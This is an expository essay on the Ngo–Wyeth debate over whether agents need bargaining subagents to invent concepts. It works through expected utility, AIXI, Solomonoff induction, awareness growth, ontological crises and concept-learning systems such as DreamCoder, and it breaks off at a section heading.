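# Whether inventing robust concepts requires an agent made of bargaining parts

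## What the dispute is about

In artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The standard theory describes an agent by one set of beliefs, represented as probabilities, and one set of goals, represented as a utility function that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Economists call this an expected utility maximizer. It is the usual formal model of a unitary agent, which uses a single set of beliefs to pursue a single set of goals.

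Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks this model misdescribes most interesting agents. He proposes coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and those consist of still smaller ones. He has argued that an agent needs this structure to invent new concepts and still cope with surprises. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematics of idealized agents, has replied that any such parts serve one set of beliefs and one set of goals.

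Suppose Ana is offered a job in another city. If we describe her as a unitary agent, she gives the job a 70% chance of working out and rates that outcome 10, a failed move −5 and staying put 4. Moving scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is higher than 4, so she goes. The ratings already take her salary and her friends into account. If we describe her as a coalition, one part of her looks after her career and another looks after her friendships. Each part has its own view of what will happen and its own stake in the result, and the friendship part can spoil the move unless it gets something in return. They agree that she will take the job and fly home every month.

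The two descriptions come apart later, when air fares double. Unitary Ana redoes the sum and drops the flights if they no longer earn their cost. Coalitional Ana may keep them, because the flights were the price of the friendship part's consent. (One such act proves little. An expected utility maximizer that put enough value on keeping promises would do the same.)

A subagent is a part that has its own beliefs and aims and can affect what the whole does. Ana's memory for faces is a part of her but has no aims, so it is not a subagent. Ngo may have a stricter definition. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes by another researcher, he suggested in conversation that a subagent needs situational awareness, roughly an ability to respond strategically to its place in the wider world.

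Ngo credits the idea's core premise to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to be intelligent by itself. Ngo adds economics to this account. His subagents have interests, strike deals and may have reason to lie to each other.

### The exchange between Wyeth and Ngo

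The argument took its present shape after a conference on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The organizers of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* set it for March 3–7, 2025, with 30 to 40 attendees. Ngo made some remarks there about coalitional agency and asked for a written response. Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whose advisers include Marcus Hutter, posted one in the comments under Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. It attributes three claims to Ngo:

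1. Agents are cooperating subagents, and this should replace the usual description in terms of beliefs and goals.
2. Robustness in hard domains, specifically those that demand concept invention, requires subagents.
3. AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency. (AIXI is Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and maximizes expected reward.)

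Wyeth noted that he was reconstructing spoken remarks and that, as far as he knew, the claims did not appear in writing. Ngo's earlier essay *Coalitional agency* had set out part of the view, however. It proposed treating an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests, though Ngo called the whole thing "speculative and vague". The essay is about how goals survive when an agent's concepts change, and it does not argue that inventing the concepts takes subagents. The main record of that claim is therefore Wyeth's wording and Ngo's answer to it.

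Wyeth objected that the claim that agents are made of subagents, taken literally, leads to an infinite regress, because every subagent would need subagents of its own. He also thought the claim was plainly false of some useful agents, such as a basic chess engine that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. Ngo accepted Wyeth's guess about where the regress stops, replying that at some depth there are agents whose domains are so simple that a lack of new concepts doesn't limit them. His example is a subagent for picking up a cup, with a horizon of about one second, which scores 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He was willing to call this subagent a utility maximizer of limited scope. His reply makes the claim much narrower than one about all agents. The chess engine is no longer a counterexample, because playing chess by search doesn't require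 new concepts.

Wyeth also wrote that forcing all of an agent's models into one ontology (one set of concepts for describing the world and its goals) is "costly and unnatural", and Ngo called this point crucial. Suppose one subagent produces a clever, convoluted plan. Another cannot fault the plan in the plan's own terms, but its rules of thumb predict failure. Ngo wants that objection to count in the decision even if nobody has translated it into the plan's terms. He argued that merging ontologies loses things much as merging political factions does, because the merged body tends to ignore some of what one side thought important. Wyeth was willing to keep several incompatible models around, but wrote, "I don't think you want them to fight with each other."

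Ngo said that Wyeth had overstated his view of AIXI. He thinks that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents converge in the limit of optimality. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every human intuition about a position because it has calculated so many lines of play, and an agent that could plan that precisely in the real world could likewise ignore any rule of thumb that conflicted with its plan. Ngo thinks agents would reach that point only well past what he would call superintelligence. Until then, he says, coalitional agency is a much better framework, even for agents significantly smarter than people. His view still makes the strong claim that AIXI is irrelevant to any agent that anyone is likely to meet.

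Wyeth then suggested that their views might be compatible. He thought it plausible that coalitions are robust at acting approximately like an agent with one set of beliefs and goals, and that Ngo was only describing their internal structure. Ngo disagreed. He said nobody knows what acting "approximately" like such an agent means in realistic conditions, because such agents, as theorists currently define them, cannot learn new concepts.

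They also disagreed about whether a coalition would last. Wyeth modelled a true coalition as one that settles matters by Nash bargaining, which selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. Suppose one subagent wants an evening at the theatre and another wants a night at home, and each scores 1 for getting its way and 0 otherwise. Either evening gives a product of 1 × 0 = 0. A fair coin toss gives each an expected score of ½, for a product of ¼, so the coalition strictly prefers the toss to either evening. No expected utility maximizer can have that preference, because it values a fair toss between two outcomes at the average of their values, which cannot exceed both. Wyeth granted that such a coalition behaves unlike any maximizer, but he expected it to collapse into one, because the subagents could toss a coin once to choose a leader and follow the leader's goals from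 then on.

Ngo answered that this wastes a great deal of value. If a compromise is worth 0.8 to each of two subagents, both do worse by tossing a coin for leadership, which is worth an expected 0.5 to each. He conceded that such compromises can be somewhat unstable, as when countries fall into dictatorship, but added that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that do not. This is an analogy, and another commenter on the thread disputed its historical accuracy. Ngo did not address Wyeth's examples from biology and machine learning, saying that he and Wyeth had intuitions that differed too much to settle in text. He agreed that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it counts as a theory.

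Later in the same thread, Wyeth wrote that he was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism, the view that ideal reasoning consists of assigning probabilities and updating them on evidence, is not a complete theory of intelligence. He had come to doubt realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers. He was still not convinced that coalitions were the right replacement, and he has since worked on AIXI. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he defends it as a useful idealization but allows that results about it will hold for real systems only asymptotically at best. In July 2026, he and colleagues founded a laboratory based on the belief that AI agents trained by reward over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. *Announcing AIXI Labs* describes this belief as still in need of rigor.

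Both men therefore expect convergence. They disagree about how close realistic agents are to it, and about whether we can infer anything about agents partway there from the end state.

### Concept invention and robustness

Concept invention means acquiring a concept that the agent previously could not represent or could not practically use. Many new ideas don't require this. Someone who knows about bicycles and electric motors can think of an electric bicycle using concepts they already have. Such recombination can be valuable and difficult, but it doesn't expand what the person can describe.

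A person with only the everyday notion of weight uses a single number for both how hard an object presses on a scale and how hard it is to get moving. On Earth the two are proportional, so one number is enough. On the Moon a hammer presses on the scale with about a sixth of the force but is just as hard to get moving, so one number can't describe both. Newton's mechanics separates mass, *m*, which stays the same, from the force of gravity on the object, *mg*, which falls because *g* drops from about 9.8 to 1.6 metres per second squared. Before learning this distinction, the person had no way to describe the hammer's behavior on the Moon, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

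The limit on computation matters too. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a room determines the room's temperature, but no engineer could design a heating system from the list. Every real agent gains a lot from the concept of temperature because it lacks the unlimited computation that would make the concept unnecessary. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that AIXI does reasonably well, under some assumptions, in all computable environments, but is itself uncomputable. It has enough computation to use any concept, so we can't infer from its success what an agent with limited computation must do.

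Ngo's case that concept invention is central comes from science. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit is enough to rule out half of the possibilities. Ngo argues in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that if every new PhD in fundamental physics had contributed a single usable bit on how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have unified them many times over. They haven't, because most of the work lies in constructing models, and he regards Bayesianism as a special case for when the relevant models already exist and exactly one of them is true. This is a fair argument against treating inquiry as only a choice among given hypotheses, but it doesn't show that inventing concepts requires bargaining. A single agent with one goal might also construct models, by some method that the Bayesian formalism leaves out.

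Bargaining enters the dispute through goals. An agent states its goals in its concepts, so new concepts can unsettle them. For example, if a courier who aims to carry as little weight as possible learns Newton's distinction between mass and force, the aim could mean minimizing either one, and on a trip to the Moon these can require different loads. Ngo's example in *Coalitional agency* is a medieval theist whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven, and who comes to believe that there are no souls and no heaven. They can drop the goal, adapt it (to avoiding torture while alive, say), or keep acting out increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which the old beliefs were true. Standard theory takes the utility function as given, so it has no rule for this. Ngo suggests that the old goals negotiate over their own revision. It is an open question whether a unitary agent could do as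 well with a fixed rule for translating goals, and this is probably a better test of his view than the invention of concepts alone.

Robustness means continuing to perform well when the situation differs from those the agent learned from or planned for. Ngo himself calls his notion of robustness "pre-theoretic", and this definition is also rough, because it doesn't say what counts as performing well. For a unitary agent, the natural measure is its own utility function, but a coalition may not have one. An experimenter can impose an outside score, such as points in a game, and test which design scores better when the game changes. But a coalition that does better on this test has shown that it is good at serving a single objective, which is what Wyeth thinks coalitions are for.

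### Three grades of plurality

"Made of many parts" can describe several different structures, and most of the evidence people cite in this debate bears on only one of them.

An agent is plural in hypotheses when it holds several models of the world at once and weights them by a single rule. For example, a doctor might attribute a fever to influenza with 60% confidence, to a bacterial infection with 30% and to something rarer with 10%, then revise those numbers when the blood test comes back. AIXI is also plural in this sense, with infinitely many hypotheses. A hypothesis can gain or lose weight, but it is no better or worse off either way.

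An agent is plural in parts when it computes with separate modules that all serve one objective. For example, a chess program usually has one component that searches through sequences of moves and another that scores the resulting positions. Engineers can replace one without replacing the other, but both serve the goal of winning the game.

The contested grade is plurality in interests, where the parts receive separate rewards or have different goals, and so must compete or bargain. For example, in a firm that pays its sales staff by the order and its repair staff by how few machines come back, each group knows things the other does not and has a reason to distort what it reports. The sales staff will play down a customer's unusual requirements, and the repair staff will exaggerate the risk.

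That temptation gives a rough test. If a part could do better for itself by misreporting what it knows, the agent is plural in interests. The doctor's hypotheses and the chess program's components fail the test because they have nothing to gain. The test is less demanding than a requirement of situational awareness, since a simple program with its own reward could pass it without any grasp of its surroundings. Wyeth adds a condition that a serious case for Ngo should also meet. The parts must be large enough, relative to the whole, that one can meaningfully view them as negotiators with distinct objectives, and their compromise must decide what the whole does. A brain cell that is agent-like in some minimal way would not count. Ngo's essay suggests a similar limit, since he finds situational awareness plausible for subagents that amount to broad worldviews, but less and less plausible for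 lower-level ones.

Few people on either side deny that capable agents consider many hypotheses and have many parts. Evidence that an AI system keeps many models, or sends different problems to different modules, is therefore compatible with both views.

### Three readings of "requires"

The strongest version of the claim that concept invention requires subagents is that they are logically necessary, so no possible agent could invent concepts robustly without them. An impossibility theorem would prove this, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Ngo does not seem to hold this version, since he thinks the two kinds of agent converge in the limit. His remark that agents with a single set of beliefs and goals cannot learn new concepts sounds like a logical claim, but he restricts it to such agents as theorists "currently characterize them", and a better definition might remove the obstacle.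 Wyeth's proposed counterexample is MC-AIXI-CTW, a small working approximation to AIXI that learns a variety of games from scratch. It shows flexibility without subagents, but it is much less clear that it shows concept invention.

A more modest reading is that subagents are necessary in practice for any agent with limited computation. This reading best fits what Ngo wrote to Wyeth, and it is mostly an empirical matter. A good test would hold the number of modules and the total computation fixed, vary only whether the modules have separate rewards or a shared one, and set tasks that require new concepts. A consistent advantage for separate rewards would favor Ngo. Comparing ten learners with one would not be enough, because the ten also differ from the one in their hypotheses and number of parts. A single-objective system that invents concepts in open-ended domains with a comparable amount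 of computation would count against him. So would signs that separate interests fade during training, as Wyeth predicts when he writes that further optimization will turn most subagents into "gears". If a single-objective system succeeds, a defender of Ngo can always suppose that it contains hidden subagents, but this reply is only convincing if the defender said beforehand what a hidden subagent would look like and then finds one.

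On the weakest reading, an agent doesn't have to be made of subagents, but describing it that way is most useful. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, takes roughly this position in the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency*. He is interested in systems with at least two layers that are useful to regard as agents, and regrets the lack of a good mathematical formalism for them. The description is worth having if a model that gives the parts their own beliefs and goals predicts the behavior of the whole better than a single utility function of similar complexity. It isn't worth having if the parts add nothing to the prediction once the goals of the whole are known, which is Wyeth's argument about the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks like one animal.

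Descriptions can also be useful to different degrees, and no single one has to be the most useful for every purpose. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth writes that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, that he does not expect a very clean theory of limited ones, and that different models may suit different aspects of agency. A commenter replied that anomalies in the present theory suggest that a much better one remains to be found. If Wyeth is right that different models may suit different aspects, a coalitional description could be the best one available for some purposes and still tell us little about how a mind has to work.

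## Can a single Bayesian agent acquire concepts it did not start with?

Bayes' rule updates an agent's confidence only in hypotheses it has already thought of. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose Ben thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and he sees three heads in a row. The fair coin gets 0.5 × ⅛ = 0.0625 and the two-headed coin gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Ben should now be 89% confident that the coin has two heads. If the real cause is a magnet under the table, no number of tosses will lead him to that explanation, because he never gave it any probability.

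Ngo thinks that most of science is about coming up with new hypotheses. His more basic objection to Bayesianism is that it assigns probabilities to propositions, which are either true or false, whereas he thinks people should reason with whole models, which can be more or less true. For example, a spherical model of the Earth works well for astronomy but is useless for choosing where to ski.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies how minds form concepts, replied that a Bayesian can do all of this. On his account, a proposition has a probability only inside some model of the world, and that model can be of any size and complexity. The meaning of a vague sentence is then another unknown in the model, which depends on context and on what the speaker intended. Wentworth agreed that Bayesianism says little or nothing about how to build the model, but he denied that it hinders that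 work. Ngo counts this gap against Bayesianism, whereas Wentworth considers building the model a separate job.

Ngo later answered that vagueness is different from uncertainty. Suppose someone deals with the vagueness of "sphere" by giving "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of 0.85. All points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its center, so the laws of probability require this person to give at least 0.85 to the claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its center. But that claim is clearly false, because the Earth has mountains. Wentworth could reply that "sphere" means "roughly round" in one sentence and "exactly round" in the other. Ngo expects clever replies like this but doesn't think they address the core problem. He would rather treat vagueness as a choice of language, perhaps one that an agent's subagents have to coordinate on, but he hasn't formalized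 this yet.

### Starting with every program

A unitary agent could escape Ben's problem by starting with every hypothesis a computer can express. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, worked out how in the 1960s. In his method, each program is a string of 0s and 1s and serves as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The agent runs all the programs, discards any whose output has not matched the data, and predicts the next symbol by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

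Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever fits them, and so does a 20-bit program that prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. If no other programs fit the data, the probability that the next symbol is 0 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

This method guarantees a limit on how much worse the mixture's predictions can be than those of a program that describes the truth. The mixture's probability for any data is a sum over programs, so it is at least as large as any one program's contribution. If a 1,000-bit program describes the truth, the mixture gives the data at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the true program gives. Surprise, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so the mixture's total surprise is at most 1,000 bits more than the true program's, however long the data go on.

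Every computable concept is therefore present from the start. A program that predicts using Newton's distinction between mass and weight contains code that keeps the two apart. The agent gave that program a positive probability before it saw anything, and observations on the Moon only raise that probability. The same is true of temperature, genes, inflation and any other concept that a computer could use to make predictions. If it takes 500 bits to write the concept down, an agent that doesn't start with it ready-made accumulates roughly 500 extra bits of surprise over its whole life.

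AIXI adds actions to this scheme. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. For each plan, AIXI averages the total rewards that the surviving programs predict, using the programs' weights and allowing for what it will learn along the way. It then starts on the plan with the highest average. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 10 under programs that hold 20% of the weight and nothing under the rest, while walking away gives a reward of 1 under all of them. AIXI pulls the lever, because the average reward for pulling it is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1 for walking away.

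This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks bargaining parts are logically necessary. In a world that a computer could simulate, AIXI can exploit any concept without such parts. It can still go wrong. In the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth notes that a malign hypothesis with too much initial weight could leave AIXI persistently mistaken about where its rewards come from. But AIXI doesn't invent concepts either, because it has them all from the start. No physical agent could do the same by searching through every possible string of bits, since there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits and only around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For that reason, Ngo doesn't regard Solomonoff's method as idealized thinking.

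Wyeth defends AIXI by arguing that modern AI has turned out to resemble it, because developers first train a network to predict and then train it on rewards, and the result is close to a black-box predictive model. This argument doesn't depend on anyone listing programs. He grants that reward training produces behavior without exposing any explicit planning. His argument is a reasonable case for AIXI as a rough picture of what such systems do, but it doesn't explain how a network of limited size acquires the concepts it uses to predict.

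A commenter on *We are confused about agency* argued that a full theory of agents with limited computation should approach the theory of agents with unlimited computation as the limit rises. Wyeth agreed that any clean theory would have to meet this condition, but replied that the condition doesn't prove such a theory exists. He was about 65% confident that it is simply wrong to say researchers lack the basic concepts for understanding agency.

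### An approximation that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of AIXI built for ordinary computers. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the list of all programs with a much smaller set of hypotheses called context trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. One tree might look only at the last bit, while another might also look at the bit before it if the last bit was a 1. There are 5 trees that look back at most two bits, 26 that look back at most three, and 458,330 that look back at most five. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, averages over all of them without handling each one separately. To plan, the agent samples many possible futures from this average and favors the actions that lead to the most reward.

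With no game-specific rules, the same agent learned small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the board. It also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeated rock after every win with rock and otherwise chose at random. The best strategy against this opponent is to play scissors until you lose to rock, then play paper for a certain win. This averages 0.25 points a round, and the agent came close to that score. In the poker game, it came close to the best possible average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. In Pac-Man, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points.

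Veness and colleagues fixed the family of trees before play began, and the agent only changed the weights within it, which is a reason to doubt that it acquired the concept of a ghost. The family excludes any pattern that depends on history further back than the trees cover. Patterns inside the family can still take a lot of experience to learn, because each branch keeps its own statistics. What the agent learns about three in a row along the top of a tic-tac-toe board doesn't help it with three in a row along the bottom, so it has no general notion of a line. Its success is therefore weak evidence that an agent without subagents can invent concepts.

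### When a new theory turns up

A limited agent will sometimes encounter a possibility it had never considered, which philosophers call awareness growth. Imagine a doctor in 1980 who is 60% confident that stress causes stomach ulcers and 40% confident that diet does. She then hears that a bacterium might be responsible. She can't apply Bayes' rule, because the rule updates an existing probability and she never assigned one to the bacterial hypothesis.

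The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule removes it and keeps the ratios among the remaining possibilities unchanged. Karni and Vierø's rule does the same when a new possibility is added, keeping the ratios among the old ones unchanged. If the doctor gives the bacterium a probability of 0.20, she multiplies her old probabilities by 0.80, which gives 0.48 for stress and 0.32 for diet and keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

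The rule doesn't explain why the bacterium hypothesis gets 0.20. She could have given it 0.05, leaving 0.57 and 0.38 for the other two, or 0.50, leaving 0.30 and 0.20, and their ratio would still be 3 to 2. The rule also doesn't explain how anyone came up with the hypothesis.

She could have set aside a probability of 0.20 for "something I haven't thought of" and assigned it to the new theory once it was formulated. But then she would have trouble learning in the meantime. To update on a patient's test results, she needs to know how likely those results are under each hypothesis, and nobody can say that for a theory that hasn't been formulated.

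Philosophers have also questioned whether the old ratios should stay fixed. Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives a counterexample. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". You then realize there may be another tenant, and you give that person 0.2. If you preserve the ratio of Bob to the landlord, each gets 0.4. But "a tenant is singing" now gets 0.6, so its ratio to the landlord changes from 1:1 to 3:2. You can't preserve both ratios, so the rule needs a further principle for choosing which descriptions it applies to.

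*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) describes a case in which your partner claims to be working late but turns up at your best friend's house. You suspect an affair until somebody mentions that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. Suppose you start 10% confident in an affair and 90% confident in ordinary friendship, and the secret visit has a probability of 0.5 given an affair and 0.01 given friendship. Multiplying gives 0.05 and 0.009, so an affair is 85% likely. If thinking of the party raises the probability of the visit given friendship to 0.1, the products become 0.05 and 0.09, and an affair is only 36% likely. The ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities should clearly change here, because the new possibility affects how well friendship explains the visit.

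These are gaps in the Bayesian account, but they aren't evidence for coalitions. If the doctor's mind were made of bargaining subagents, it would have to decide how many votes to give the subagent that argues for the bacterium, and it would still need a way to think of the bacterium. Even Garrabrant induction, which replaces hypotheses with traders in a market, draws on a list of traders fixed in advance.

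### Goals stated in old concepts

Losing a concept can be worse than lacking one when a goal depends on it. Ngo's medieval believer wants above all to reach heaven, then comes to think that heaven doesn't exist. This can't happen to AIXI, because its goal is to maximize a number that arrives through an input channel, and it never has to restate that goal however much its picture of the world changes. But its designers can't give it heaven, or anything else in the world, as a goal. They can only try to make the number track what they want.

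*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for agents that do have goals about the world. Each ontology, old and new, is a set of states with the probabilities of moving between them under each action. The procedure looks for a translation from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and for another translation in the reverse direction. A translation is good if acting in the new model and then translating the result gives nearly the same answer as translating first and then acting in the old model. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities. If a robot valued the left half of a corridor at 0 and the right half at 1, a newly discovered middle section that translates into each half with probability 0.5 is worth 0.5.

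The procedure needs no negotiation, but it can give strange answers. Suppose that in the believer's old model virtuous people go to heaven and wicked people go to hell, but in the new one they all simply die. If the new model still records how each person lived, "died virtuous" matches "in heaven" perfectly, since a virtuous life leads to both and both are permanent. The believer would go on pursuing a virtuous death as if it were heaven, which is one of the outcomes Ngo lists.

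Some of people's values seem to survive a change in their understanding of the world better than others. In the forum exchange *which values are stable under ontology*, one participant points out that people didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that they were made of atoms and had no immortal souls. Another replies that religious values may be less stable, because believers think God has a unique metaphysical status. Whether a value survives plausibly depends on why someone held it, which a utility function doesn't record.

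In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo has since proposed that a goal is a model of how one wants the world to be, as when an architect has a particular cathedral in mind. A utility function usually scores every possible world on a few simple features. A commenter compared the utility function to a table of a program's outputs and the goal-model to its source code. If something important to the goal turns out not to exist, an agent with a goal-model can see what that thing was for and try to repair the rest. Ngo calls the proposal "fairly inchoate" and says he doesn't know what a world-model is either.

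A single agent could keep its reasons and make such repairs by itself. But if one subagent in a bargaining agent wants only heaven, and there is no heaven, that subagent gains nothing from any option. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of the subagents' gains, which is then zero for every option, so it can't choose between them. Someone must work out what the subagent should want now before the bargaining can start. Ngo may have an answer, but his suggestion that old goals negotiate over their own revision doesn't yet include one.

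### Programs that add to their own language

Engineers have built systems that create new concepts under a single objective. An early and influential one was DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021. It starts with a small programming language and a set of problems, and writes programs to solve them. It then looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions and adds the useful ones to the language as new commands. It also trains a neural network to guess which commands a problem will need, then repeats the process with the larger language.

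DreamCoder chooses which commands to add based, in effect, on how much writing each one saves. Suppose 20 programs contain the same 30-symbol routine. Writing it out each time takes 600 symbols, while defining it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 30 + 20 = 50. A routine that occurs only once would take 31 symbols with a definition and 30 without, so DreamCoder would not add it.

In one run, DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers. It first built a command for finding the largest number in a list, used that to build one for the *n*th largest, and then sorted a list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. Its original language could already express this program, but Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute-force search in that language would take more than 10⁷² years. Using the commands it had learned, DreamCoder found it in minutes. It had gained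 a concept that it previously had no practical way of using, though none of its parts had interests of their own.

*Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chaudhry, 2026) applies a similar idea inside a language model that represents its input as lists of 4,096 numbers. When the model's next-word prediction shows signs of uncertainty, such as two words with nearly equal probabilities, the system generates several candidate concepts. Each concept picks out 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional space. The system adds a candidate to its library only if the reduction in error exceeds a penalty for complexity. It also merges concepts that work well together and drops those it rarely uses. When a stored concept seems relevant, the system strengthens the part of the model's internal state that lies along that concept's directions.

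Chaudhry added this system to Mistral-7B, a small open language model from 2023, without changing the model's original weights. Scores rose by 12 to 18 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and by 8 to 14 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Chaudhry writes that the candidates "compete", but each is a block of numbers that can't gain anything by misreporting what it contains. The method selects among parts that serve the designer's objective. It is also unclear how new the concepts are, because the method adds to the internal state a scaled copy of whatever already lies along the concept's 16 directions. If nothing lies there, it adds nothing, and one active concept can at most double what is there. This is closer to amplifying a faint signal than to creating a new one, although amplifying a signal that was too faint to use may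 be just what a model with limited computation needs.

Both systems are evidence against the claim that inventing concepts requires parts with separate interests. But Ngo's claim is about robust agents in open-ended domains, and people chose the problems and the measure of success for these systems. Neither system had to decide what was worth understanding or cope with a change in its own goals. Neither project compared its system with a version whose concepts earned separate rewards, so a coalition might still have done better.

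### When the truth is not on the list

Solomonoff's guarantee depends on realizability, meaning that the true program has to be on the list. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show when this is a fair assumption. Alexei plays a video game that is much smaller than he is, and he affects it only from outside, through the controls. AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. A complete model of that world would have to cover everything in it, including Emmy and the model in her head, so it can't fit in her head.

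There is a logical obstacle as well as a lack of space. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a machine that runs the same predictor and always outputs the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The machine is computable, yet the predictor never gives the right symbol a probability above one half. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem because it is uncomputable, but for the same reason no program on its list can describe a world that contains another copy of the mixture. Limits on running time create a similar gap. Averaging over all programs that finish within a minute takes more than a minute, so the average is not one of those programs.

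Demski and Garrabrant treat subagents with their own interests as a hazard of limited thinking, and don't suggest that Emmy needs them. They warn that she might start up other optimizers while thinking, and that these could grow powerful and work against her. She would need to avoid creating them, or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her own goals.

Wyeth traces his doubts about Bayesianism to conversations with Ngo, Demski and others, and to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's arguments against realizability. He still favors the Bayesian approach when one can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth. When one can't, he now sees Bayesian learning as just one way to combine expert advice, though an unusually principled one.

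Prediction with expert advice is a branch of learning theory that aims to do nearly as well as the best of a set of experts, without assuming that any of them is right. One standard method, Hedge, gives every expert a weight and multiplies it after each round by *e* to the power of −*ηL*, where *L* is the expert's loss and *η* controls how fast the weights change. Suppose the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the expert gave to what happened. With *η* = 1, the multiplier is *p*, so the update is Bayes' rule. *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* (2024) describes this equivalence, which holds only for that loss. In a reply to Aram (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Hutter explained that other losses require combining the experts somewhat differently to get good guarantees.

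A harder problem is that real experts know about some things and not others. *a simple explanation of incomplete models* describes a magician who flips a coin while your friends predict the results. Joe understands only the odd-numbered flips, and Carl understands only the even-numbered ones. If each says 50% on the flips he doesn't understand and you apply Bayes' rule, you can end up ignoring Joe, even though only he can help you predict the odd flips. Suppose odd flips land heads 80% of the time and even flips always land heads. Joe's average surprise is then about 1.72 bits per pair of flips, while Carl's is 1 bit. After 20 flips, the typical odds are roughly 150 to 1 in Carl's favor.

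One remedy is to treat each combination of friends as a single hypothesis, with one for odd flips and one for even flips. Ten friends make 100 combinations. This restores the Bayesian guarantee, but six kinds of flip would make a million combinations. The post therefore recommends using partial models when time is short and merging them into one Bayesian picture when there is time to think. Ngo could accept the first half of this advice and Wyeth the second. Both halves require someone to keep track of what Joe and Carl are each good at, but neither requires Joe and Carl to want different things.

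Chiang and Wyeth, in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* (2025), asked whether Solomonoff's mixture can itself make use of experts that each predict only part of the time. They found that the ordinary mixture can do so only in a weak form, but that a modified version can do so fully if it has a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device, impossible to build, that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. On any data, the modified mixture's total surprise is at most the sum of each expert's surprise while it is active, plus the number of bits needed to describe the experts and the times at which they switch. This result doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. So a single mixture with no internal interests can make full use of part-time experts, at least with such an oracle.

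In August 2026, Wyeth posted a proof that brings the ideal closer to something a computer could do. The algorithm, which he worked out with Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, gives a Bayesian mixture of all computable probability distributions that is "anytime computable". This means a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, though it can never show that they have settled. Nobody can tell in general which programs define a proper probability distribution, so the algorithm checks each program in stages. At the first sign of inconsistency, it stops and substitutes a well-behaved distribution that agrees with the program's output up to that point.

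The new mixture is a proper probability distribution, unlike Solomonoff's, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. It still does nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run, although Solomonoff's mixture beats it on some sequences. Wyeth suggests that this weakens the case for treating Solomonoff's mixture as the natural starting point. But the estimates can take arbitrarily long to settle, so the result is of little use to an agent that must decide by a fixed time.

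Two days later, in *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, Wyeth wrote that in science "the true hypothesis often hasn't occurred to you yet." The essay describes how researchers get ideas by working on one mathematical problem while hoping to understand another. Solomonoff induction seemed to him a poor model of this, because its reasoning has no limits. An agent that has already run every program can't learn anything from a proof. He wondered whether Garrabrant induction might be rich enough to model this process better.

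## How internal markets, auctions and votes are meant to work

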